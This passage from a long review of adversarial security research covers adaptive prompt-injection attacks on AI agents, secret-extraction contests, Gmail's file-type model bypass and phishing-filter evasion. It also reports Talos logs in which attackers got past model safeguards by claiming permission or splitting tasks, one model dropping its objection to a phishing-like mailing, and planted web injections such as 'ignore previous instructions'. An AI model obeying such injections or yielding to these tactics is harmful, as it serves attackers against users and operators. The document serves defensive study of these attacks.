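| Secret knowledge: a hidden check, unknown to the attacker, reveals tampering | Data Sentinel | – | every case tested |
| | MELON | 23% | 95% |

The percentages are shares of test cases, and the static ones come from the team's own runs of AgentDojo's standard attack. Those runs used Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MELON, which protected Llama 3.3, and MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. Several static rates are well above the near-zero rates that developers first reported, perhaps because the team used different models and settings. Comparing the adaptive results with the developers' figures therefore somewhat exaggerates the effect of adaptation. But in every row with both a static and an adaptive rate, the adaptive attack raised the success rate by more than 60 percentage points. Some increases were smaller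 with other models. When Spotlighting protected GPT-5 Mini, for example, the rate rose from 0% to 47%.

The team searched for attacks in four ways. The first, a gradient method, needs access to the model's internals, and the team considered it unreliable and used it only against RPO. The second is reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model reads how the defence works, makes five attempts per session and learns from the scores over 32 sessions per case. The third is an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, up to a limit of 800 queries. The fourth was an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who could watch the agent respond to each attempt but did not know whether a defence was in place.

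As a group, the people did better than the search program. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the program succeeded in 69%. But only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

The results look very different when counted by submission instead of by scenario. Participants beat MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without the defence. With PromptGuard protecting Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. A filter can hardly make an attack easier, so the success rate per submission must also depend on who took part and how often they resubmitted attacks that worked. The contest encouraged resubmission by rewarding shorter attacks.

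The team's counts of attempts give a rough idea of how hard each defence was to break, although the team did not set out to measure this. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 attempts with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. But PIGuard also reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary office tasks from 74% to 39%.

The team did not test defences in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted material, because the attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Such agents can do only a limited range of tasks, since they cannot change their plans in response to what they read.

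### Longer contests

Some defences seem effective only because the test is short. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, researchers from Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI, and the University of Michigan used a program to attack a model that held three secrets. The program sent ten prompts per round. Between rounds, it rewrote its most successful prompts, looked for patterns in the model's refusals and picked underused strategies. The study covered nine configurations, including one with no defence, and more than 20,000 attacks.

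After 25 rounds, none of the defended models had revealed all of its secrets, and the researchers continued for up to 500 rounds. The model revealed all or nearly all of its secrets in round 39 when a filter screened its input, in round 49 when its instructions forbade disclosure, and in round 84 when markers separated the user's text from the instructions. Ranking the instructions by priority worked until round 247, and repeating the security rules at the end of the prompt worked until round 277. Each breakthrough came abruptly after a long stretch of near-zero scores, so a tester who stopped during that stretch would have had no warning. The round numbers appear to come from one run per defence, so luck may explain small differences between them.

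Combining all the defences except the filter on replies worked much better than using any one of them. In 5,000 attacks this combination leaked 23 times, and the model never revealed a complete secret, only its name or scraps of its instructions. The filter on replies let nothing through, but its test was easier than that result suggests. Both the filter and the scoring program looked for exact matches, so neither would have noticed a secret that the model spelled out letter by letter or put into code.

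Jain and colleagues measured the effect of extra rounds more directly. They wrote 21 scenarios, such as a coding assistant that must not reveal a previous user's password, and used three language models both as attackers and as defenders. Every pairing of attacker and defender played each scenario five times, making 945 contests in all. The attacker could make up to 15 attempts, and after each one it saw the defender's reply and whether the attempt had succeeded. Each attempt started a new conversation for the defender.

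| Defending model | Successful contests, first attempt only | Successful contests, up to 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, when the researchers stopped to limit computing costs. A broader scoring rule, which searched the defender's whole output for forbidden text, raised the number of successes from 108 to 152.

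More attempts could help an attacker by chance alone, without any learning. To check this, the researchers gave attackers 15 attempts each in three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those who could not see their earlier attempts won none. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, so most of the gain in these scenarios came from learning.

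The defending model also did better when it could see earlier attempts. In another small experiment, attackers won 17 of 54 contests in that condition, compared with 31 of 54 when each attempt opened a new conversation. An operator who lets strangers open unlimited new conversations gives up that advantage.

### Defences outside the model

Most of the defences described so far are meant to recognise hostile text or make the model resist it. An out-of-band defence instead checks the model's actions, in case the model is fooled. For example, a program outside the model might stop an assistant from inviting anyone to a channel while it is summarising email. The attacker then has to reach the goal through permitted actions or get the rules changed.

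Narisetty and colleagues, who work for the agent-security company LaunchSafe, argue that most of the evidence for such defences still comes from static tests. They propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the rules and tries several approaches:

- searching for text that gets past the check
- disguising where a piece of information came from
- persuading the user to approve a harmful action
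- leaking information indirectly, through side effects that the rules do not cover

Testers would record how often harmful actions succeed, how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much extra computing the defence needs.

The team first reports results for Progent, a defence that checks each of an agent's actions against a list of permissions. A language model writes the permissions and can revise them as the agent works. In tests using three of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces and a small open model, attacks succeeded in an average of 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. The team then wrote an adaptive attack to persuade the permission-writing model that the harmful action was legitimate. It succeeded in 2.6% of cases, less often than the standard attack.

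This is weak evidence that Progent can withstand an adaptive attacker. The adaptive attack was a single template written by hand. Nobody revised it in response to failures, and repeated revision is what makes other adaptive attacks effective. The team suspects that the polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey the planted instruction. One of the three workplaces had no successful attacks even without Progent, and excluding it gives averages of about 39%, 6% and 4%.

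Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed while under attack from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Progent's developers had reported that their adaptive attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, which agrees with the new results. Neither test rules out that a program could succeed by searching persistently for a harmful goal reachable through permitted actions.

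### When the defence learns too

In most of these tests the defence stays the same while the attacker improves. A real operator would respond to a successful attack, and some researchers have begun to simulate both sides.

In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent accumulate written security rules. After the agent finishes a task, a judge (the same language model in a separate role) reviews the full record. If the agent did something harmful, the system writes a rule describing the warning signs and the right response. It shows the agent relevant rules in later tasks. Two published attack programs, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, attacked the agent. They received its replies and could revise their prompts a fixed number of times for each harmful request.

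For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the learning defence reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 98% of requests to 17.8%, and X-Teaming's from 50% to 7.8%. With the best of the four rival defences, the success rates were 79.7% and 35.2%. In a separate run of 100 requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded ten times, and those successes typically took 11.5 rounds of revision instead of 3. Early requests were the most dangerous because the agent had not yet written any rules.

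An experiment with another model, GLM-5.2, tested how much the agent gained by continuing to add rules. Over a series of requests, X-Teaming succeeded 23.4% of the time against the undefended agent, 13.4% when the agent stopped adding rules after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when it kept adding them. Rules from the first 100 requests therefore accounted for about 10 of the 14 percentage points of reduction. This suggests that many of the attacks resembled each other, which may not be true when attackers deliberately vary their methods.

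Neither attack program was designed for this defence. An attacker who understood it might try to plant misleading lessons in the agent's memory. Le and colleagues acknowledge this danger for self-improving agents in general. The judge also sometimes misclassified legitimate tasks as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar legitimate work.

In *OpenEvoShield*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 rounds of attacks on groups of cooperating AI agents. One or more agents in a group had secret instructions to mislead the others, and a detector tried to identify them. The attacks stayed stable for the first 30 rounds. Over the next 40, the researchers introduced a new variant every five rounds, and in the last 30 they used kinds of attack the detector had never seen. The honest agents' behaviour also changed gradually. After each round, the detector received the correct answers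 and updated itself.

On one set of prompt injections, the success rate against the learning detector rose from 20.1% in the opening phase to 28.5% in the last. Against the strongest detector that did not learn, it rose from 23.3% to 62.5%. The later attacks were also more effective against groups with no defence, where success rose from 41.5% to 73.8%, so the non-learning detector's ageing can explain only part of the increase against it. The learning detector took five to eight rounds to recover from a new variant. New variants arrived every five rounds, so the next one sometimes came before it had fully recovered.

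The misbehaving agents could change their arguments when other agents disagreed, but the researchers introduced new kinds of attack on their own schedule, regardless of what the detector caught. The experiment therefore measured how well a detector performs under drift, not against attackers who adapt to it. Zhang and colleagues leave adaptive adversaries to future work. The detector was also given the truth about every round immediately, an advantage few operators have.

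*Whetstones* (Luo, 2026) comes closer to a real confrontation by running malware against working defences on isolated machines. A generator produces variants of one program with different settings, and the successful variants guide the next generation. The level of defence chosen for an experiment ranges from almost nothing to patrols that look for the malware every 90 seconds and shut it down. The machines record how long the malware survives and whether it completes its tasks, and these records determine its success, rather than a score assigned by a researcher.

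Luo reports four generations. Under a blacklist defence, the malware triggered no alerts, so nothing favoured one variant over another. When the defence began to look for suspicious behaviour, it eliminated all nine variants. A change of settings in the third generation made the malware do worse. In the fourth, one variant survived all three of its runs and completed its tasks undetected. A variant with a 50% chance of surviving each run would survive all three one time in eight, so this variant's true survival rate is very uncertain. Luo registers experiments in advance and adds the results later, so an experiment listed in *Whetstones* may not have taken place.

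### Goals, costs, alternatives and delays

Researchers choose the attacker's goal, and they need one that is easy to score. In one scenario by Jain and colleagues, the attacker wins if a certain account number appears in a to-do list, even if the entry tells somebody to investigate a suspicious transfer, which would gain a thief nothing. In the contest in *The Attacker Moves Second*, participants earned more for shorter attacks, whereas a criminal would probably care more about whether the victim noticed.

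Failed attempts by a laboratory attacker usually use up only computing time. Nobody closes the attacker's account, traces the payments or calls the police. Luo's malware can be shut down, but its author loses no income when that happens. Security researchers traditionally assume an attacker with ample resources, though people disagree about whether that is the right standard for defences in everyday use.

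The attacker in these tests also cannot switch targets. A phisher whose emails stop arriving can look for a company with a worse filter, and may do so after five failures. The search program that broke most of the 12 defences could make up to 800 attempts against the same target because it had no other way to succeed. These tests cannot measure displacement, the movement of attacks to other targets, so they may overstate the attacks a defence will face and miss the harm done elsewhere.

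Feedback in these tests is also unusually fast. Participants in the contest watched the agent respond to their text, and the attackers in the 945 contests learned at once whether they had succeeded. Outside the lab, someone who plants instructions on a web page may never find out whether an AI agent read them. The agent that writes its own rules also gets a verdict at the end of every task, and real operators seldom get one.

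Real attackers may be as strong as laboratory ones, or stronger. Jain and colleagues point out that language models playing the attacker may refuse to use some strategies. A criminal group can also spend longer on a valuable target than a researcher with a fixed budget. The number of rounds a defence survives in the laboratory therefore cannot be converted into days of protection. It took 277 rounds, or about 2,770 prompts, to break one of Swept AI's defences. A program might send that many in an afternoon, or it might take far more effort than most attackers would make.

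## What attackers do to defences in use

Attackers observed outside the laboratory mostly use simple methods that require few resources, and these often work. The evidence comes from one company's logs, an operator's account of its own system, a contest, files that criminals left exposed, and a search of the public web. None of these sources follows the same attackers before and after a defence changed, so they are better evidence of which methods attackers use than of how attackers adapt.

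### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues first looked for evasion in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two reports by searching for "evasion" and six by searching for "adversarial machine learning". Few victims would describe an attack in those words, so the team turned to the logs of the commercial phishing filter.

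The researchers restricted the search to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most often in July 2022. The filter analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and gave uncertain results for 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers had to look at screenshots of 4,600 of these to find 100 that somebody might have designed to fool the filter. The other 4,500 had uncertain results for unrelated reasons, such as a new company logo missing from the training data.

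The tricks on the 100 pages were mostly crude. Twenty-five pages showed the company's name in an altered style, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 used cropping and 11 had a stretched logo. Sixteen left out the company's name, 13 had no logo, and six had neither. Some pages combined several tricks, so the counts for all the tricks add up to 147. Many of the tricks interfere with software that reads text in images, and phishers have used them for decades.

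Some of these phishers may still have used gradients. An attacker could have used an optimisation program to find the right amount of blur, and the page would look the same. Apruzzese and colleagues say that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. It is also possible to see evasion where there was none, since a page may lack a logo only because the phisher was lazy.

The 100 pages in the sample are attacks that only partly worked, because the sample excludes any that the filter passed with confidence. A filter might, for example, block pages scoring above 0.9, allow those below 0.1 and send the rest to an analyst. If a phisher blurred the logo on a page that would normally score 0.97, the score might drop to 0.6, and an analyst would see the page. A better trick that lowered the score to 0.05 would get the page through without anyone looking at it.

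The number of missing attacks could be large. If the pages that the team didn't review were like the ones it did, the uncertain group contained about 200 evasive pages. The team also did not examine a sample of the pages that the filter allowed, and even a sample with no evasions could have left hundreds undetected. For example, if the filter had allowed 300,000 pages that month and an analyst had found no evasion in a random sample of 3,000, the analyst could only have ruled out, at 95% confidence, a rate above about one in 1,000, or 300 pages.

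Phishers also had trouble finding out how this filter had judged a page. They would have had to subscribe to the company's product, load the page, and wait for it to appear on a blocklist.

### Facebook's four layers

Facebook checks for scripts, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and forbidden content, so a blocked spammer has to guess which check caught them. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom works for Facebook's parent company Meta, call these four checks the automation, access, activity and application layers. The automation layer covers reading pages as well as posting, whether the user is logged in or not. The access layer also has to catch stolen access tokens, which are digital keys to somebody's account. The activity layer looks at how users connect with others and how fast they act, since spammers tend to stand out in both. The neural networks that researchers usually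 attack are mainly in the application layer, which Facebook regards as the last line of defence.

Any of these layers may block a post that a spammer makes from a script through a stolen account. If the script triggered the block, rewriting the text fifty times will not get the post through, and the spammer may wrongly conclude that the content classifier is very good. Changing the script, the account and the text together might work, but the spammer would have made all three changes without learning which one mattered.

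The layers also share information. If the access layer flags an account as suspicious but the evidence is too weak to block it, the activity layer may allow the account fewer actions per hour. A separate component then selects the response, which may be to ban the user, remove the post, show a puzzle that is hard for bots, or wait. The same post can get different responses for reasons outside the spammer's control. Laboratory attackers improve by comparing the scores of successive attempts, but that comparison would often mislead them on Facebook.

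This is an operator's description of its own design, with no figures on how much spam each layer stops or how much gets past all four. It explains why it is difficult for spammers to adapt but doesn't show how often they succeed.

### Counting queries in an evasion contest

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it needs. A 2021 contest showed how misleading this can be. The organisers gave contestants ten phishing pages and seven detectors. Contestants had to alter each page's code without changing its appearance, so that every detector gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. They could submit without limit for 42 days. The organisers ranked them by successful evasions and then by the number of queries.

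Four teams beat all seven detectors with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The fourth team used 31 times as many queries as the winners, but query counts don't measure human effort. The winners were two scientists from Kaspersky who finished on the last day, using sophisticated changes that relied on their knowledge of web pages. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team made most of its queries with a program, which probably took little work.

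If everyone had worked full time, the winners would have spent 84 person-days and the third-placed contestant 12. The true difference is probably smaller, because the winners reported that they had waited to see how others did. They had planned to build copies of the detectors, which takes many queries, but changed their minds when they saw that the leader had made only a few hundred. The scoring rule therefore led them to spend more time to save queries. A criminal would do the same only if queries were expensive or likely to attract attention.

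The contest also gives a rough upper limit on the effort needed to defeat ordinary phishing detectors in 2021, since one skilled person did it in 12 days. That person could see each detector's exact score, but the phishers in the July 2022 logs could not.

### Attackers' own prompt logs

In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of attackers' conversations with AI models. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex save records of users' prompts on the computer where the tools run. Hackers had accidentally exposed some of these records online, as Axios reported in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The records are unusual evidence because they include failed attempts and what the attacker did next, which a filter's logs seldom include.

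Talos found that most users who got past a model's safeguards claimed to have permission or divided the work into pieces that looked harmless separately. It found no sophisticated disguises. In one case a model objected that a planned mass mailing was close to phishing, then backed down when the user claimed that the recipients were former members of their service. In another operation, which ran largely unattended and broke into organisations mainly in Southeast Asia, Talos saw little or no sign that the models had refused anything.

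Refusals sometimes delayed attackers. One person who wanted to flood websites with traffic, and who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, argued at length with a model that began to object only after it had written the basic tool. A Spanish-speaking attacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade a model to probe apps on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to an "uncensored" model, meaning one without such safeguards. That model did the work quickly, and in at least one case the attacker copied an app's database with more than 1,300 users. A count of refusals would have recorded a success for the first model's safeguard, although the attack was displaced to another model and went ahead.

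The results depended heavily on the user's skill. Beginners got malicious programs that worked to some extent but couldn't repair or improve them, while experts built effective tools for breaking into systems. A safeguard that stops only beginners therefore prevents less harm than the share of users it blocks would suggest.

Talos concludes that guardrails "did not provide much protection". The logs support this for the cases it describes, but readers cannot calculate how often guardrails failed, because Talos does not report how many logs it collected or how many requests the models refused. People who gave up after an early refusal would have left little to find. Careful attackers are also less likely to leave their files exposed, so the collection probably overrepresents careless ones. Some users were, or may have been, legitimate security testers, so helping them was not necessarily a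 mistake. The findings concern safeguards against hacking, where the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. They provide little evidence about the separate classifiers that some companies use to block help with biological or chemical weapons.

### Prompt injections on public web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues published one of the first large counts of instructions planted on web pages for AI systems. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 telltale phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude pages that only discussed the subject. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, websites).

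Injections found through two other search services brought the total to 15,387, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The most common template told the AI system to return random numbers. Some injections had more than one aim. Nearly 8,900 were meant to disrupt or degrade the system reading the page, about 4,100 to stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 to make bots reveal themselves. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. About four in five of the Common Crawl injections were in the site operator's own content. Many of these "attackers" are therefore probably website owners who consider themselves victims of AI scrapers.

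Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the same pages to see how long the injections had been there. Of the pages with an archived copy, 93.1% already contained an injection three months earlier, 77.3% six months earlier and 65.8% a year earlier. These figures are not survival rates, because the team started with pages that had an injection in October 2025 and worked backwards, which left out pages whose owners had removed an injection before then.

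In another check, the team reloaded pages in January 2026 and found that about 34% of the injections embedded in ordinary page elements were gone, for example because a job listing had closed. The two checks cover different sets of injections and can't be combined, but some injections clearly disappear quickly. Neither check shows whether anyone rewrote an injection because AI systems had ignored it. Dated records from a product that encounters injections would be better for finding that out.

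The team also tested whether the injections worked. They chose 100 different injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials.

| Models | Trials | Followed the injection | Pointed out the injection | Ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium, open | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
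| Large, open | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

Small models followed injected instructions most often, but medium models followed them slightly less often than large ones, so size alone does not explain the results. Small models followed 8% of the injections in plain text, which removes the clues that an instruction was hidden. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 0.2% for the raw web server response. Part of that difference is misleading, because about a quarter of the raw responses caused an error, usually by being too long for the model. In six cases, a model warned about the injection but still followed it.

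These rates are far below those of laboratory attackers who can revise their text, as in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The web injections were fixed strings, and most of their writers had probably never seen how a model responded. Summarising a page is also a simple task, and the team did not test whether an injection could make an agent take a harmful action.

The search could find only explicit, mostly English phrases that the team already knew. It would have missed injections in images, subtler persuasion, and pages that show the injection only to AI agents. A competent attacker has good reasons to use any of these. The number of injections may be growing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

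### The strongest attacker or the likely one

Researchers disagree about how much evidence of real attacks should influence the testing of defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoAdvExBench* that "the only metric that matters for security is robustness against the strongest attack". This position is compatible with the evidence that phishers blur logos. Attackers stop looking once they find something that works, so crude attacks may only mean that the defences are weak. Once a filter can handle blurred logos, phishers will have a reason to try something harder, and a defender who has tested only against blur will be unprepared.

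Apruzzese and colleagues think that researchers should pay more attention to costs. Like Evtimov and colleagues, they see the purpose of a defence as making attacks more expensive, and they add that defences cost money too. Of the 88 research papers they surveyed, 27% did not mention economics. They also warn against threat models in which an attacker with very little knowledge or access uses an elaborate method, because a real attacker might reach the same goal more simply. In the discussion about Sophos's priorities, the company's head of AI, Konstantin Berlin, added that calculating an adversarial example is cheap, but building a tool that produces many different attacks without a recognisable pattern is expensive.

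Some simple arithmetic makes the disagreement more precise. An attack is worth making if

F/n + c/p < V

where F is the cost of devising the method, n is the number of successes before defenders catch on, c is the cost of each attempt, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and V is the gain from a success. A worst-case test looks for a method with a high p and usually pays little attention to F. A cost-based test has to estimate all five quantities.

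If the time of the contestant who needed 12 days is worth $500 a day, F is $6,000. If each attempt costs 10 cents and one in 20 succeeds, c/p is $2. Against a single victim the method costs $6,002 per success, which would deter most thieves, but against 3,000 victims it costs $4. The effort an expert needs to develop a method therefore protects a defender only while others cannot copy it. Nearly all of the web injections came from 54 templates, which suggests that copying is common. By the same arithmetic, a defender can make an attack unprofitable without lowering p, by noticing a new method early and keeping n small.

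The field evidence supports the cost-based view of what to fix first. If blurred logos can confuse a phishing filter, or a model accepts any claim of permission, those flaws need fixing before gradient-based attacks are addressed. Worst-case testing is also a poor way to choose between defences if a determined attacker eventually defeats nearly all of them. Two filters may both fail after enough attempts, but one may cost the attacker ten times as much to defeat.

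But the same evidence is a weak basis for predicting what attackers will do when a defence improves. The attackers Talos observed used simple methods against safeguards that those methods could beat, so the logs don't show what the attackers would have done if the methods had failed. The three samples also don't show that sophisticated attackers are rare, because each over-represents crude ones: the phishing sample leaves out complete successes, Talos's collection depends on attackers' carelessness, and the web search depends on familiar phrases.

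The cost-based side also has a measurement problem. Although the contest recorded every query and the date of every submission, it is still unclear who put in the most work. Outside a contest, defenders can rarely observe F or V, so an estimate of what an attack costs "a likely attacker" may be little more than a guess about who that attacker is.

How much the strongest attackers matter depends on how the harm is distributed. Spam does damage through its total volume, so an operator can tolerate a few highly skilled spammers if it raises costs for the rest. With a safeguard against help in making a biological weapon, a single success could matter more than a million failed attempts, and the attacker's gain may not be financial. The typical attacker's ability is then nearly irrelevant, and it seems right to devote most of the effort to testing against the strongest attacker the defender can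 find.

### When expertise becomes cheaper

A judgement based on how much effort an attack takes goes out of date when attacks become easier, and AI is making some of them easier. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can do one kind of expert work, breaking defences for image classifiers. An agent receives a paper describing a defence and the defence's code, and has to write a program that produces images that fool the defended classifier. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research and 24 simplified ones from a student course.

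The first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, reports that the best agent defeated 21% of the real defences. The later conference version reports 37% for the best combination of agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet defeated 13% of the real defences and the newer Claude Opus 4 defeated 30%, while on the student exercises they scored 75% and 79%. Testing only on the exercises would have shown almost no progress. Much stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

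The test is better evidence about research than about crime. The agent has the defence's code, which a phisher rarely has. Other researchers had also already published attacks on some of the defences, although Carlini and colleagues found that giving the agent a paper describing such an attack hardly helped. In 2025 human experts still routinely did better than automated attacks on language models, according to *The Attacker Moves Second*. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents given more than 30 published attack methods for language models devised new ones that outperformed all of them.

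Real attackers have also begun to automate, though with different methods. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it linked to cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to other models. A forecast based on attackers' behaviour in the summer would have been wrong by the autumn. Two months before the warning, Martin had written in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

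The NCSC saw attackers exploit only known weaknesses, and said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. The methods stayed the same, but c in the inequality fell. This fits the agency's expectation in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

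The autumn's attacks support only part of the worst-case argument. Attackers became more dangerous within months, as its proponents would expect, but they did so by repeating familiar attacks more cheaply. None of the field studies here shows criminals adopting the optimised attacks that researchers use in the laboratory. The NCSC's evidence is also limited to incidents that organisations noticed and reported. Current tools are "noisy", which makes them easy to detect, but the agency warns that future ones may be quieter. If they are, reported attacks could fall while successful ones rise.

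## A defence taken from the laboratory into Gmail

By October 2025 Google had changed the way Gmail scans attachments, because its researchers had found that altering a few bytes of an infected file could send it to the wrong malware scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack, five defences that fell short and the one that Gmail adopted. Few defences from research papers are deployed in a real product. Nothing has been published about how the Gmail defence has performed since deployment, so nobody outside Google can tell how well it has worked against real attackers.

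### How Gmail chooses a scanner

Gmail handles too many attachments to run every malware scanner on each one. It was already processing more than 300 billion a week when Google published *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020). Nasr and colleagues describe three stages. A fast scanner first looks for signatures, which are patterns known from earlier malware. If it finds nothing, a second stage identifies the file's type. The file then goes to a slower scanner built for that type, such as PDFs or Windows programs.

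In the second stage, Gmail uses a model called Magika alongside older tools that follow handwritten rules. The model reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, *Magika*, 2024). A small neural network then gives a probability for each of 113 file types. If none is high enough, Magika labels the file only as text or unknown. It identified about 99% of 1.2 million test files correctly. According to Google's *Magika* (2024), this accuracy allowed the company to send 11% more files to its specialised scanners for malicious documents.

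A file that reaches the wrong scanner escapes the checks designed for it. Google's scanner for Office documents, for example, takes a document apart, extracts the small programs embedded in it and undoes attempts to disguise their code. A scanner for Windows programs doesn't need to do any of this. An attacker who can get a document misidentified therefore avoids the hardest part of the job, which is fooling a scanner built for documents.

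Gmail has other protections that might still catch the file. Slides from a talk, *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*, show several scanners feeding a "decision engine" and a "policy engine". For people and organisations at risk of targeted attacks, Gmail can add a sandbox, an isolated machine where it opens a file and watches what happens.

Fratantonio and colleagues had warned that attackers could study Magika, which anyone can download, and make small changes to a file so that the model misidentifies its type. Gmail adopted Magika anyway because it recognised many file types better than the older tools. At the time of the attack, Gmail was using the same model that was publicly available.

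### Thirteen bytes and one delivered file

Nasr and colleagues first tested the public model on 1,130 files, ten of each type, without checking whether the altered files would still open. Changing five bytes was enough to make the model misidentify 90% of the files. They then tested seven common formats, including PDFs, ZIP archives, Office documents and Linux programs, and changed only bytes that do not affect how a file works. Under this restriction, the attack needed 13 bytes to succeed in 90% of cases, and with more bytes it always succeeded.

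These percentages measure how often files were misidentified, not how often malware was delivered. Most of the 1,130 files were probably harmless, because they came from Magika's test data, and its developers had left out any VirusTotal file that an antivirus product flagged. That hardly matters for a test of Magika, which identifies a file's type, not whether it is malicious. But the experiments didn't include a malware scanner, so they cannot show how often the wrong scanner would still have caught the malware.

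To test the whole system, the team ran one demonstration with Gmail's permission. It sent an altered malicious PDF to a second account it controlled, and Gmail delivered the file. Gmail's other rules made this harder than fooling Magika alone. The older file-type tools also had to misidentify the file, and Gmail appears to send anything named as a PDF to the PDF scanner, however Magika classifies it. The team therefore sent the file without its .pdf extension. The file opened normally on one version of Linux, but many recipients would have had trouble opening it.

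The team also chose a sample that popular antivirus products had already missed, so that it would get past the signature check. One delivery proves that the route existed, but the success rate could have been 5% or 95%.

Even so, criminals could more plausibly use gradients here than in most cases. Phishers have to keep a bank's logo recognisable to their victims, but nobody looks at the bytes of a PDF, and an attacker could download the model that Gmail was using. Nasr and colleagues present the case as an exception to the rule that real attackers have easier methods, though they report no criminal who used this attack.

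### Five defences that fell short

The obvious remedy was to give Gmail a private model different from the public one. The team assumed that an attacker would still know Magika's design, have similar training data and be able to train their own models. Such an attacker can try a transfer attack, making a file that fools their own models in the hope that it also fools Gmail's.

| Defence | Result | Why it fell short |
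|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model from a different random start | With ten changed bytes, 35% of files fooled the private model, compared with about 90% in a direct attack | The attacker can train several models and fool them all at once |
| Use a different architecture | Fewer attacks transferred than with retraining alone | The attacker can train models with varied architectures |
| Hide which bytes the model reads | Far fewer attacks transferred from a single model | With thousands of models, the attacker succeeded on more than 90% of files |
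| Adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered files | The model resisted small changes | Larger changes succeeded nearly every time, and accuracy fell |
| Separate the public and private models ("similarity unpairing") | Fewer attacks transferred, with little loss of accuracy | The attacker can train more models by the same method |

Four of the five defences failed for much the same reason. A change that fools a large and varied group of models probably exploits something that any model learns about file types, including Gmail's private model, rather than an accident of one model's training. These defences therefore mainly increased the amount of computing the attacker needed.

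With hidden preprocessing, for example, the private model read bytes from slightly different places in the file, so some of the attacker's changes had no effect. But each segment could move by only a few hundred bytes, so the attacker covered the possibilities well enough by training up to 4,096 models on randomly chosen positions. An attacker who could also see how the private model classified test files needed less computation. This may assume too much access, because someone who emails a file to their own Gmail account normally learns only whether it arrived.

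Adversarial training had the opposite problem, because it made the model less accurate for Gmail. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when the team trained the model to withstand 10 changed bytes, and to below 90% when they trained it to withstand 15. A drop of two percentage points would mean another 2 billion misidentified files in every 100 billion, though the real number could be quite different because the test set contained equal numbers of each file type and ordinary mail does not. An attacker could also change a few more bytes than the model was trained to withstand.

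In similarity unpairing, the developers instead adjust the public model until its gradients differ from the private model's, so that a change to a file that looks promising against the public model has little effect on the private one. This helps against an attacker who uses only the adjusted public model. It would not affect copies of the original Magika already downloaded, so Gmail would also need a private model unlike the original.

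### Scrambling the input with a secret key

Gmail adopted a different kind of preprocessing, which scrambles the 1,536 bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. The developers train the model on bytes scrambled with the same key.

The scrambling comes from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so Magika's input makes 96 blocks. In each round, the cipher replaces every byte with another, moves bytes around within the block and mixes them together, and the key affects the result. Full encryption takes at least ten rounds. In standard AES, changing one byte of a block alters four bytes after one full round and all 16 after two, so extra rounds quickly destroy the similarities between files of the same type.

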